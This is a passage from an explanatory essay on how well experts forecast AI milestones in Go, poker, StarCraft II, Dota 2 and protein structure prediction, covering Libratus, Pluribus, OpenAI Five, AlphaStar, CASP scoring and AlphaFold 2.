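The defences stopped the attacks that KataGo had trained against. The original attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even when that network was limited to 32 visits of search per move. But attacks using slightly different rings worked, though a human would find these rings no harder to handle. The "gift" attack exploits a separate weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. For their last defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. Ring attacks beat that program too. The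 researchers suspect the training method instead, because a program that only plays itself may never meet an opponent who builds such positions on purpose.

These results show that a program that beats every champion in ordinary play can still repeatedly misjudge whether a group of stones is about to be captured, which beginners learn to see. The gap between score and ability that the easy-benchmark explanation describes does exist in Go, and it is larger than anyone suspected in 2016. A champion who knew how to exploit this weakness might well have beaten AlphaGo. Nobody can check this directly, because DeepMind retired the program in 2017, but Wang and colleagues describe a similar attack by another group on a copy of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program. The attack won 65% of games at 800 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that the copy is at least as strong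 as a top-200 professional.

The milestone still counts, and the forecasts still missed it. Coulom was answering a question about winning without a handicap, and Levy was predicting world-champion level. Neither asked for a program that nobody could trick, and Levy's reasons for 2035 concerned the difficulty of playing well. The weakness did not help AlphaGo win either, since a blind spot can only make a program lose games. No opponent in the matches had time to prepare such an attack, and Lee Sedol played only five games. Wang and colleagues used more than 2,000 days of GPU time on the ring attack, and as far as they know, nobody had exploited the flaw during the three years in which enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo.

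## Poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2

Unlike Go players, who see the whole board, poker players cannot see each other's cards. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units, and everyone acts at once instead of taking turns as in Go. Programs reached professional level in all three games between January 2017 and October 2019. Most forecasts that gave a date for these games were about right or too optimistic.

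| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting sites | January 2017 | 17–20% chance that Libratus would beat four poker professionals | It won | 2.3 to 2.6 bits |
| AI researchers (median) | 2016 | Play good enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2019 | Pluribus, 2019 | None |
| AI researchers (median) | 2016 | A program beats the best StarCraft players by 2020 | Not achieved by 2023 | At least 3 years too early |
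| Miles Brundage | January 2017 | 60% chance that a top-three program in the 2017 StarCraft tournament uses deep learning | The best one came fourth | 1.32 bits |
| Miles Brundage | January 2017 | 50% chance that a program beats a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018 | AlphaStar won in December 2018 | 1 bit |
| OpenAI | June 2018 | Aimed to beat top Dota 2 professionals in August 2018 | Lost in August, beat the champions in April 2019 | About 8 months too early |

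The two medians come from a survey by Katja Grace. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander later compared its forecasts with what happened. Only the odds on Libratus suggest a surprise like the one at Go.

### Libratus against four professionals

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and share five more, which the dealer turns up in stages. There are four rounds of betting, and a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers essentially solved the version with fixed bet sizes in 2015. That version has about $10^{13}$ decision points, whereas the no-limit game has $10^{161}$.

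In 2015 Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University matched its program Claudico against professionals at no-limit poker. Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of them, according to the university. The humans won, and Communications of the ACM reports that the group scrapped Claudico and started again. Sandholm and his student Noam Brown then built Libratus, which played four specialists at a Pittsburgh casino in January 2017.

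Betting sites offered odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus, according to the university's announcement of the match, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017). A bet on Libratus breaks even at 4 to 1 if the program has a 20% chance of winning, and at 5 to 1 if it has a 16.7% chance. The forecasting crowds had given AlphaGo a 64% or 65% chance against Lee Sedol. A day after play began, *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning* (Darrow, 2017) reported that Libratus was ahead.

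The bettors had little evidence about how well Libratus would play. AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui were public before the Lee Sedol match, but the obvious precedent for Libratus was Claudico's defeat. Jason Les, who had also played in 2015, compared the new program to someone who had practised for years in Antarctica and was only now meeting other players. "I don't know what to expect," he said. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reported that Jimmy Chou, another of the four human players, admitted during the match that he and his colleagues had underestimated Libratus.

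The match ended on 30 January after 120,000 hands. Libratus led by $1,766,250 in chips, or $14.72 a hand, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb). The big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, was $100, so Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand. It also beat each of the four players individually.

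Brown and Sandholm (2017) also tested Libratus against their previous program, Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer poker championship. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by 12 and 24 mbb per hand, and Libratus beat it by 63 ± 28 mbb per hand. As with AlphaGo, a forecaster extrapolating from earlier programs would have missed the sudden improvement.

### How the match reduced luck

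The organizers paired the professionals and dealt mirrored hands, so each player received the cards that Libratus held against the other member of the pair. The two sat in separate rooms so that neither could learn the other's cards. Suppose Libratus gets two aces against Kim and wins $300, while Kim's partner gets the same aces against Libratus and wins $250. The aces helped each side once, so the $50 difference reflects how well each side played them.

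Mirroring leaves some luck in the result, because a hand that ends early at one table may continue at the other. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, the probability of a result this extreme if neither side were better. This puts the margin about 3.6 standard errors above zero, which gives a rough idea of how noisy the game is:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{147}{3.6} \approx 41 \text{ mbb}, \qquad 41 \times \sqrt{120{,}000} \approx 14{,}000 \text{ mbb}.$$

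The typical swing on one hand was about 14 big blinds, nearly a hundred times the average win, which is why the match had to be so long. After nine days and 49,240 hands, Libratus led by $459,154, or 93 mbb per hand. With swings that large, this lead was only about 1.5 standard errors above zero, so luck could still have explained it.

The p-value assumes that the hands were independent, but both sides changed their play during the match. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this and offer the figure as a guide to the game's variance. With a margin this large, a moderate error in the p-value would not change the conclusion.

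### Overnight repairs

Libratus starts from a blueprint, a full strategy for a simplified version of poker. Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, explain that they treated similar bets as identical, such as $500 and $501, and did the same with similar hands in the last two betting rounds. This cut the game to about $10^{12}$ decision points. The program then played the smaller game against itself and kept a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than its average choice. The most common way to use such totals is to choose action $a$ with probability

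$$\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),0)},$$

where $R(a)$ is the regret for that action. If raising has a regret of 30, calling 10 and folding −20, the program raises three times in four and otherwise calls. Over many hands, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can beat in the long run.

From the third betting round, Libratus stopped relying on the blueprint and solved the rest of each hand during play. If a professional bet an amount outside its plan, Libratus calculated a new response. Brown and Sandholm tested this method on a smaller poker game in which they could work out the worst possible loss. A program that rounded unexpected bets to the nearest planned size could lose 1,465 mbb per hand to a perfect opponent. Calculating a new response reduced that loss to 119 mbb per hand.

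In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded unexpected bets to sizes it had planned for, so the professionals could look for sizes it handled badly. Each night it picked three opening-round bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from its planned sizes. A supercomputer worked out responses, and Libratus added those that were ready by morning. It was correcting its own strategy rather than learning the four players' habits, so the fixes would work against anyone.

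These repairs made the humans' task harder than attacking a fixed program. The researchers who beat the Go program KataGo could use the same trick thousands of times because the program never changed. If Libratus had stayed the same, a damaging bet size that the professionals found on the second day would have worked until the twentieth.

It is less clear that the repairs decided the match. From the figures above, Libratus's margin rose from 93 mbb per hand in the first nine days to 185 over the rest of the match, as we would expect if the repairs helped. But the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, and Libratus was already ahead after the first nine days.

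The prize rules may also have slightly favoured the program. Each professional was guaranteed $20,000, and they split another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. A discovery that helped all four equally would have earned none of them anything extra. Brown said the four studied and strategized together anyway.

The bettors' forecast was a miss, but a smaller one than Coulom's or Levy's at Go. They gave the program about a one-in-five chance, and events with that probability happen often. They were also betting on a single match and gave no date by which machines would win. Another program, DeepStack, independently used a similar method to beat professionals who did not specialize in the two-player game, so the advance did not depend on one group's luck.

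### Pluribus and the World Series of Poker

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, which played six-player no-limit hold'em. An equilibrium strategy guarantees much less with more than two players, because a player using one can still lose because of how two opponents play against each other. Pluribus still won the main experiment, in which it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It finished ahead by an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers subtracted an estimate of how much good or bad cards had affected the results.

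That margin is about 1.9 standard errors above zero, so the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus. Pluribus also came out ahead in a second experiment, in which single professionals each played against five copies of it. It did not need a supercomputer. Its blueprint took about 12,400 core hours, whereas Libratus's blueprint and the search for an equilibrium took about 6 million.

The researchers Grace surveyed in 2016 gave 2019 as their median date for a program that could win the World Series of Poker. Alexander reports that all three judges accepted Pluribus as such a program, which makes the forecast exactly right. But a stricter judge could have left the question open, because Pluribus never entered a World Series event and its experiments differed from tournament play. Players in the experiments began every hand with the same number of chips, while tournament players carry their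 chips over from hand to hand and are eliminated when they run out.

When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the median forecast was 2027, eight years after Pluribus. Some respondents may not have heard of Pluribus, and others may have assumed that a question still on the list required something harder. Either way, the 2022 median does not show that Pluribus surprised anyone in 2019.

### Dota 2 and the restricted hero pool

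In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy a structure in each other's base. Before the game, each player picks a hero, a character with its own abilities. A program has to make about 20,000 decisions in a game, which lasts about 45 minutes.

OpenAI introduced its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, in June 2018. The company said it aimed to beat a team of top professionals that August at The International, the annual world championship, but acknowledged that it might fail. OpenAI Five lost both of its games there, one to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and one to a team of Chinese stars. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

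The delay reflects how little the program had trained by The International in August, when its training run was less than two months old. The run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The researchers attribute the eventual win mainly to scaling up existing methods, though they also modified the program more than twenty times during training.

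The match left out most of the game's heroes. Players normally choose from 117, but OpenAI Five could handle only 17, so both sides had to choose from those. Two teams of five can divide up the heroes in

$$\binom{17}{5}\binom{12}{5} \approx 4.9 \text{ million}$$

ways in the restricted game, and about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ ways in the full one. The full game is not four billion times harder, since heroes resemble one another and a player can reuse what they learn. But OG could not use a hundred heroes that they might have played in a normal match, and the program never had to deal with them. OpenAI also removed four items, because they let a player control several units at once, which would have complicated the program.

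The other terms of the match were mixed. OpenAI Five received the state of the game as data, including details that a human has to click on a unit to see. It could act 7.5 times a second, and hand-written rules decided which items it bought. Berner and colleagues do not believe the differences in information significantly biased the comparison, but they describe the program's view as an approximation and acknowledge that it also lacked some details available to humans. The test was stricter in one respect, because the publisher changed the game shortly before the match and OpenAI moved the program to the new version only eight days before it played OG.

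A few days later, OpenAI let the public look for weaknesses. From 18 to 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of them. The teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, and OpenAI counted each as a win for the program. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams won 42 games against OpenAI Five, so at least 13 of the wins were by teams that had already beaten it. If every game had carried the same risk of defeat, a team would have won about once in 173 games, so this many repeat wins suggests that some teams had found a method. Some may simply have been very good, but either way the program was beatable. The public also had only four days to look for a flaw, which gave them much less opportunity than the KataGo researchers had with a program trained to find one.

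### StarCraft II and Brundage's forecasts

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, with most of the map hidden. In January 2017 Brundage published a list of AI forecasts with probabilities. He gave a 60% chance that one of the top three programs in that year's StarCraft tournament would use deep learning. The best program that used it came fourth, so he marked the forecast wrong when he scored the list a year later, although deep learning had made progress on parts of the game.

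He also gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional by the end of 2018. He wrote that he did not know how best to judge this, since "there are many ways such a match could occur."

On 24 January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each in December 2018. The event Brundage had forecast therefore happened just before his deadline at the end of 2018, but the public had no evidence of it until after the deadline. He had since turned the forecast into a bet, so the choice between the date of the games and the date of the announcement could have decided who won the money. Because he had given the event a 50% probability, the forecast was not a miss either way.

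Brundage's *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) is a useful check on the idea that forecasters always underestimate AI. He scored himself with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. He reported 0.22, barely better than that. His sum seems to include one forecast that he had decided to leave out, and removing it gives 0.21.

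All his wrong forecasts were too optimistic. Besides the StarCraft tournament, he was wrong about speech recognition, a program applying what it had learned to new tasks, and Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a lot of exploration. He noted that this pattern should be discounted somewhat because several forecasts set a minimum but no maximum, so they could not have been too pessimistic.

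Brundage did best where he had extended a measured trend. He gave an 80% chance that the best median score on a set of Atari games would end 2017 between 300% and 500% of a professional tester's level, and it reached 434%. But the program with that score used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best score he knew of from a program with comparable resources was 223%, so the forecast would have been wrong if it had included a limit on computing power.

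### The dispute over AlphaStar's speed

In the December games, AlphaStar received information about everything its own side could see at once, while a human sees one screenful of the map at a time and has to choose where to move the camera. On the day of the announcement, a new version that had to move a camera played MaNa live and lost. MaNa repeatedly flew a few units into its base, and AlphaStar kept sending its army back to deal with them.

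One game is too little evidence to blame the loss on the camera. The new version had trained for about a week, half as long as the December versions, and MaNa had a month to think about his defeats. DeepMind had also used a different version of AlphaStar in each of the ten December games, so a weakness a player noticed in one game might have been absent from the next. The live loss suggests that the program was easier to beat than its 10–0 record implied.

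Players argued even more about speed. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute in December, compared with about 390 for MaNa, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Taken at face value, these figures mean the program was slower than its opponent.

Critics replied that the average action rates were misleading. Humans inflate their totals with repeated clicks that change nothing, while AlphaStar wasted few actions and could save its speed for battles, in which it briefly exceeded 1,000 actions per minute. It also never misclicked. In one game against MaNa, it surrounded his army with Stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance, and moved damaged ones out of danger on several sides at once, more precisely than a human with the same plan could have.

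The easy-benchmark explanation applies here to a competitive game. People valued StarCraft as a test of planning with incomplete information, but a program can win some battles with a worse plan if it controls its units better than any human. Opponents' efforts to win could not remove this advantage, because MaNa had no way to make AlphaStar click more slowly. Speed does not fully explain AlphaStar's wins, though, because the program still had to build an economy and an army that could compete with a professional's.

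DeepMind then tested AlphaStar under stricter rules. It had to view the map through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, though a single action could combine selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league on the public server, with each of the game's three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It therefore kept most of its skill under the restrictions, but many professionals could still have ranked above it.

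### What counts as beating the best players

A forecast that a program would "beat the best players" by the end of 2019 could have been right or wrong in each game, depending on the terms.

| Game | Terms | Result by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | Two players, against specialists | Won, January 2017 |
| Poker | Six players, equal chips at the start of each hand | Won, 2019 |
| Poker | A real World Series tournament | Untested |
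| Dota 2 | World champions, 17 heroes | Won, April 2019 |
| Dota 2 | World champions, all 117 heroes | Untested |
| StarCraft II | Two professionals, no camera | Won, December 2018 |
| StarCraft II | One professional, with a camera | Lost, January 2019 |
| StarCraft II | The best players, with a camera and limited actions | Not shown |

The full StarCraft question in the 2016 survey specified a program that beats the best human players at least half the time when given a video of the screen. AlphaStar read the game's data directly and never played a formal match against the reigning world champion under the stricter rules. Alexander still listed the milestone as unmet in 2023, which makes the median forecast of 2020 too early. If the December wins count, the forecast was slightly too late.

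Neither reading gives a surprise like the one in Go. Pluribus arrived when researchers expected it, OpenAI Five arrived later than its makers had hoped, and AlphaStar was within the range of what Brundage thought possible. Forecasters badly underestimated only Libratus, and the evidence for that is a few days of betting odds.

DeepMind's success at Go probably helped forecasters. The survey and Brundage's list both came after a program trained with deep learning beat Lee Sedol, and by January 2017 forecasters also knew that rich companies were working on games. Similar programs were no longer a surprise. Forecasts of MATH scores likewise improved after the first large jump.

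### Could the tests have been easy?

None of these games had an answer key that could leak. Libratus developed its strategy without copying human play, and *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey of game-playing programs, describes Libratus's training as needing no expert knowledge of poker. AlphaStar started by imitating recorded human games, which taught it openings and common responses. DeepMind then improved it by having versions play one another. The recordings didn't contain the right response to MaNa's next move.

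Of the three games, only StarCraft II has a clear way to win without much of the skill people had in mind. In Dota 2, OpenAI Five's instant view of every visible unit could have helped in a similar way, though it is hard to say how much. Quick reactions don't help in poker, where the task is to bluff and read bets.

The AIs played under favourable conditions in all three games. Libratus used about 600 of a supercomputer's 846 nodes, but this matters less in hindsight because Pluribus needed so little computing power. The missing heroes in Dota 2 matter more, because no one has shown how OpenAI Five would have done with the full set. Its win over OG therefore supports a forecast about restricted Dota but doesn't settle one about the normal game.

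Luck is hardest to rule out in Dota 2. If two teams are evenly matched, a given one wins both of the first two games a quarter of the time, so the 2–0 result alone is weak evidence of who was better. The thousands of public games show that OpenAI Five was very strong, but few of its opponents in those games were as good as OG. In StarCraft II, a player evenly matched with its opponents would win all ten December games about once in a thousand attempts. However, TLO normally played a different race from the one he used against AlphaStar, so his five losses are weaker evidence than MaNa's.

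## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which there are about twenty kinds. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, folds around a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule. This pocket lets the iron take up and release oxygen, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* (2026) explains.

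Biologists can easily read a protein's sequence of amino acids from its gene. Finding the protein's shape is much harder, because they usually have to grow crystals of it and study how the crystals scatter X-rays, which can take years. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence instead. Researchers had worked on this for about half a century when DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the single proteins in a 2020 test about as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

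### Why CASP withholds the answers

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did poorly in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some successes may have been "postdiction", in which researchers predict structures they already know. This need not be dishonest, because someone who knows the right answer can keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer. The method may then fail on the next protein. According to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, even careful tests on published structures can bias predictions towards the known result.

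In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, to test methods on structures that nobody had published. It has run every two years since.

1. **Collecting targets.** Laboratories tell the organizers about proteins whose structures they have just worked out or expect to work out soon. They must keep the data out of papers, preprints and conference talks until the predictions are in.
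2. **Predicting.** The organizers publish the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to return a structure, and automatic servers have 72 hours.
3. **Assessing.** Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. They know the groups only by number, and they cannot compete in the categories they judge.
4. **Publishing.** The organizers release all the predictions and scores, and the participants meet to discuss them.

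The fourteenth round, CASP14, took place in 2020. The organizers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), reports that 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions. The organizers divided the single-protein targets into 96 units for scoring and sorted these by how closely they resembled published structures. The hardest class, free modelling, contains units for which a sequence search finds no related protein of known structure.

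### How CASP scores a prediction

The main score is the global distance test, GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and measure how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its true position. They use angstroms (Å), and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. The score is

$$\text{GDT}_{\text{TS}} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4},$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids within $d$ Å of the right place. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and a prediction puts 100 of them within 1 Å, 140 within 2 Å, 180 within 4 Å and all 200 within 8 Å. The four percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, so the prediction scores 77.5.

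A random structure scores about 20. At 50, the predicted chain usually follows the right overall path, and above 80 the details are increasingly correct. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory structure, because experiments also contain errors, while Lupas and colleagues put the threshold at 95.

### The record up to 2018

Predictions in the first round were poor. In 1997, after the second round, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". The only reliable method was to find a related protein with a known structure and copy its shape. Predictions improved somewhat until 2002 as better search tools found more distant relatives. Lupas and colleagues report that overall progress then largely stalled until 2016.

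Progress came from evolutionary evidence. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, a second mutation that makes the other smaller can restore the fit. The two therefore tend to change together across related proteins from many species. Researchers align the related sequences and look for such pairs to infer which parts of the chain are in contact.

For many years, predicting contacts from amino acids that change together worked poorly, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Precision, the share of a method's most confident predicted contacts that were real, stayed at a little over 20%. New statistical methods considered all the pairs at once, which helped separate direct contacts from indirect ones, and the best precision reached 47% at CASP12 in 2016. Deep learning raised it to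 70% at CASP13 in 2018, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, an overview of that round by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019).

DeepMind first entered in 2018, with the original AlphaFold, and won. Its network predicted how far apart each pair of amino acids was likely to be, and a separate step then adjusted the chain to fit those distances. The best scores on the hardest targets rose from about 40 to over 60. Other groups had also improved, and AlphaFold had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

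Some participants misjudged even this round. They expected the winner to be Jinbo Xu of the University of Chicago, who had published a similar method a few weeks before the results.

### What AlQuraishi forecast, and when

Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, competed at CASP13. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he estimated that AlphaFold had made nearly two rounds' worth of progress in one. If the trend continued, he wrote, the problem of predicting the chain's overall path might be solved "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years". He estimated that the mean GDT_TS would then be about 85.

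He qualified this forecast heavily. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and he thought people might have left the conference too optimistic. DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event, and its engineering skill might not produce a second jump.

After CASP14, he wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he had predicted a median score between 70 and 90 at CASP15 in 2022. This is looser than his published forecast, which gave a mean of 85 and no range. He also recalled expecting scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s, but admitted that he "never wrote it". He recalled expecting a typical error of 4 Å by 2022.

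AlQuraishi's recollection of his forecast is more believable because it makes him look worse, while people tend to remember their old forecasts as closer to the truth than they were. When some people on Twitter credited him with predicting the result, he replied that he "most certainly had not". However, he wrote this in the excitement of the result, when recalling a late predicted date would have made the achievement look greater.

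### The result at CASP14

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. About two-thirds of the 96 units had a prediction that scored above 90. Moult explained in Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that on moderately difficult targets, other teams' best predictions typically scored 75, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90.

A median of 92.4 means that nearly every amino acid in a typical prediction was close to its true position. For example, a prediction would score 92.4 if all of its amino acids were within 2 Å of their true positions and about 70% were within 1 Å. AlQuraishi had expected a median of about 80, even after hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved.

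By one count, AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction on 88 of 97 targets, while Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four on which another group scored higher. AlphaFold 2 submitted 93 predictions, so the targets it didn't enter probably explain most of the difference.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlQuraishi, published in December 2018 | Mean score of about 85 in 2022, if the trend held | Best predictions scored about 85 on the hardest targets in 2020 | About 2 years too late |
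| AlQuraishi, recalled in 2020 | Median score of 70 to 90 in 2022 | 92.4 in 2020 | At least 2 years too late |
| AlQuraishi, recalled in 2020 | Typical error of 4 Å in 2022 | 1.6 Å in 2020 | At least 2 years too late |
| AlQuraishi, recalled in 2020 | Most scores above 90 in the late 2020s | About two-thirds above 90 in 2020 | About 8 years too late |
| Metaculus crowd, 2021–2022 | 90% chance that an Alphabet company would win CASP15 | None did | 3.3 bits |

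The published forecast therefore missed by much less than the recalled one. He seems to have been averaging over free-modelling targets, so the table compares his 85 with the hardest targets in 2020. Rising from a little over 60 to 85 in two rounds takes about 12 points a round, so his trend implied a score in the low seventies at CASP14. AlphaFold 2 again made two rounds' progress in one. His forecast also depended heavily on his starting point, since a trend fitted to the years from 2002 to 2014 would have been almost flat and given no date.

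AlQuraishi's larger error, of eight years, concerns fine detail, and the only evidence for it is his own memory. Levy explained his error on Go by saying he hadn't expected a rich company to take an interest. That explanation is hard to apply to AlQuraishi, who had just watched DeepMind win and had considered whether it would do so well again. His forecast of a 4 Å error was about right for the next-best group, so he underestimated DeepMind but not the rest of the field.

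Other dated forecasts from before CASP14 are hard to find. Janet Thornton, a structural biologist and former CASP assessor, told *Nature* that she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime, but she said so after the result and gave no earlier date. In 2018 AlQuraishi also predicted that academic groups could catch up with AlphaFold quickly, because he attributed about half of its improvement to simple ideas and the rest to engineering. By 2020 other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold.

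The Metaculus forecast missed in the other direction. In *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), 127 forecasters gave a 90% chance that Google's parent company or one of its subsidiaries would win. They were right about the technology, since many of the leading groups at CASP15 built on AlphaFold 2, but DeepMind didn't enter.

### What changed in AlphaFold 2

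DeepMind first tried to extend the 2018 program but eventually stopped making progress, according to John Jumper, who led the team. It then redesigned the system, and two of the changes help explain the jump.

The first AlphaFold reduced the alignment of related sequences to statistics about pairs of amino acids. AlphaFold 2 kept the sequences themselves and processed them with attention, a technique from language models in which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. It could therefore learn to ignore sequences that didn't belong in the alignment and use patterns involving three or more amino acids. It could also reprocess the sequences, using a rough prediction of the protein's shape to weigh how informative each one was.

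DeepMind also trained the system end to end, so training adjusted every part of it to improve the final structure. The first AlphaFold's network had learned only to predict distances, and such predictions can contradict one another. For example, if atom A is 4 Å from B and B is 4 Å from C, then A cannot be 10 Å from C, but a network that predicts each distance separately may still predict 10 Å. A system that outputs the structure itself has to resolve such conflicts.

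AlQuraishi had built one of the first end-to-end programs for this problem. It did poorly at CASP13, partly because it used much less evolutionary information than its rivals. End-to-end design was also one of the main ideas behind AlphaFold 2, yet by his own account he expected this level of accuracy to take until the end of the decade. He was right that progress would need new ideas, but they came much sooner than he thought.

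### Could the answers have leaked?

At a meeting in August 2020, when the assessors knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow".

For almost ten years, Andrei Lupas's laboratory had held X-ray measurements of a membrane protein from a heat-loving microbe without being able to work out its structure. X-ray experiments record how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but they lose part of the information needed to reconstruct the shape. A sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply the missing part and a poor one can't, so the laboratory could use its measurements to test predictions. The organizers added the protein to CASP14 as target T1100. The model from group 427, AlphaFold 2, scored about 80, and the next-best groups scored about 55. With the AlphaFold 2 model,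 the laboratory had its structure in half an hour.

Nobody knew the structure of one hard target when AlphaFold 2 predicted it, so the answer could not have leaked. AlphaFold 2's score on that protein was close to its usual score on hard targets, which suggests, though from a single case, that leaks don't explain its scores on the others.

A harder objection is that withheld structures may resemble published ones. DeepMind trained its program on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known structures. Some critics on social media suspected that the program had overfitted, or fitted its training examples too closely to work on different proteins. AlQuraishi replied that CASP deliberately looks for proteins unlike the known ones, and that the other groups did much worse on the same targets.

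The second reply is weaker because it shows only that the targets weren't easy for everyone. A larger network might still have memorized more of the archive than its rivals had. Better evidence comes from comparing scores on targets that were more and less similar to known structures. If AlphaFold 2 had relied on close copies, its scores should have fallen sharply on targets that had none. But the trend line for the best predictions fell only from about 95 on the easiest targets to about 85 on the hardest. In the free-modelling class, three-quarters of the targets had a prediction scoring 80 or more.

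Even that small decline may not be due to the program, because laboratories had measured the hardest proteins less precisely. The comparison is limited, though, because free modelling means only that a sequence search finds no relative. The archive may still contain the protein's shape under a very different sequence. AlphaFold 2 could therefore do well without predicting new kinds of shape. It still had to identify the right shape without a known relative as a guide and then place the atoms accurately, which other groups with the same archive could not do.

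### Weak points, terms and luck

GDT_TS covers only one atom in each amino acid, so a program could in principle score well without getting the chemistry right. The score ignores the side chains, which stick out from the main chain and often carry out the protein's function. AlphaFold 2 placed the side chains well too, and half of its predictions had a typical error below 2.1 Å across all atoms. The model of T1100 also passed a practical test that didn't depend on GDT_TS.

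Some of the program's lowest scores came from faults in the test. Only five of its predictions scored below 70. Three were of proteins whose shape is changed by their neighbours in a larger complex, and CASP hadn't told the entrants about those neighbours. Laboratories had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance. When researchers re-examined one of these, they found that the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the laboratory's own structure did.

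The terms of the contest were fairly generous. AlphaFold 2 entered as an ordinary group, with three weeks for each target, so it could take days to produce a structure. People also had time to step in, as when the team could see from the program's error estimates that it had done badly on a coronavirus protein. Entrants could use any public database of sequences and structures, and DeepMind could afford more computing power than a university laboratory. These terms don't excuse AlQuraishi's forecast, since he predicted CASP scores under the same rules and set no limit on resources.

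Luck with the targets cannot explain the 2020 jump, because the CASP organizers measured the difficulty of that year's targets and found them harder than those of the previous few rounds. AlQuraishi had worried that the targets might be easy, which was possible because CASP uses new proteins every time.

### An easier task than experts thought

AlQuraishi concluded that structure prediction had turned out to be "easier than we anticipated". He was referring to the task rather than the benchmark, and meant that a solution had been closer than anyone knew. He wrote that, before 2020, nobody could tell whether it would take a year, a decade or a century.

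A chain folds because of forces between its atoms, so many researchers assumed that accurate prediction would eventually require simulating those forces. This was the field's main mistake. In 2008 CASP added a category for refining rough models, on the assumption that data-based methods would reach a limit and further accuracy would have to come from physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the 2020 results suggested this assumption was wrong. No refinement method came near the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 reached directly. AlQuraishi thought that in 2018 he might have called such accuracy impossible without simulation. A better test would not have corrected the mistake, which resembles Levy's belief that programmers would have to extract Go knowledge from experts.

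Lupas and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson and asked whether the problem had been too hard for people to solve. Skilled scientists had spent decades failing to find the rules that a network learned from data. The two views are compatible because the patterns were easy enough for the right network to learn from an archive of structures that had taken billions of dollars to build, even though people could not write them down.

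### Was the problem solved?

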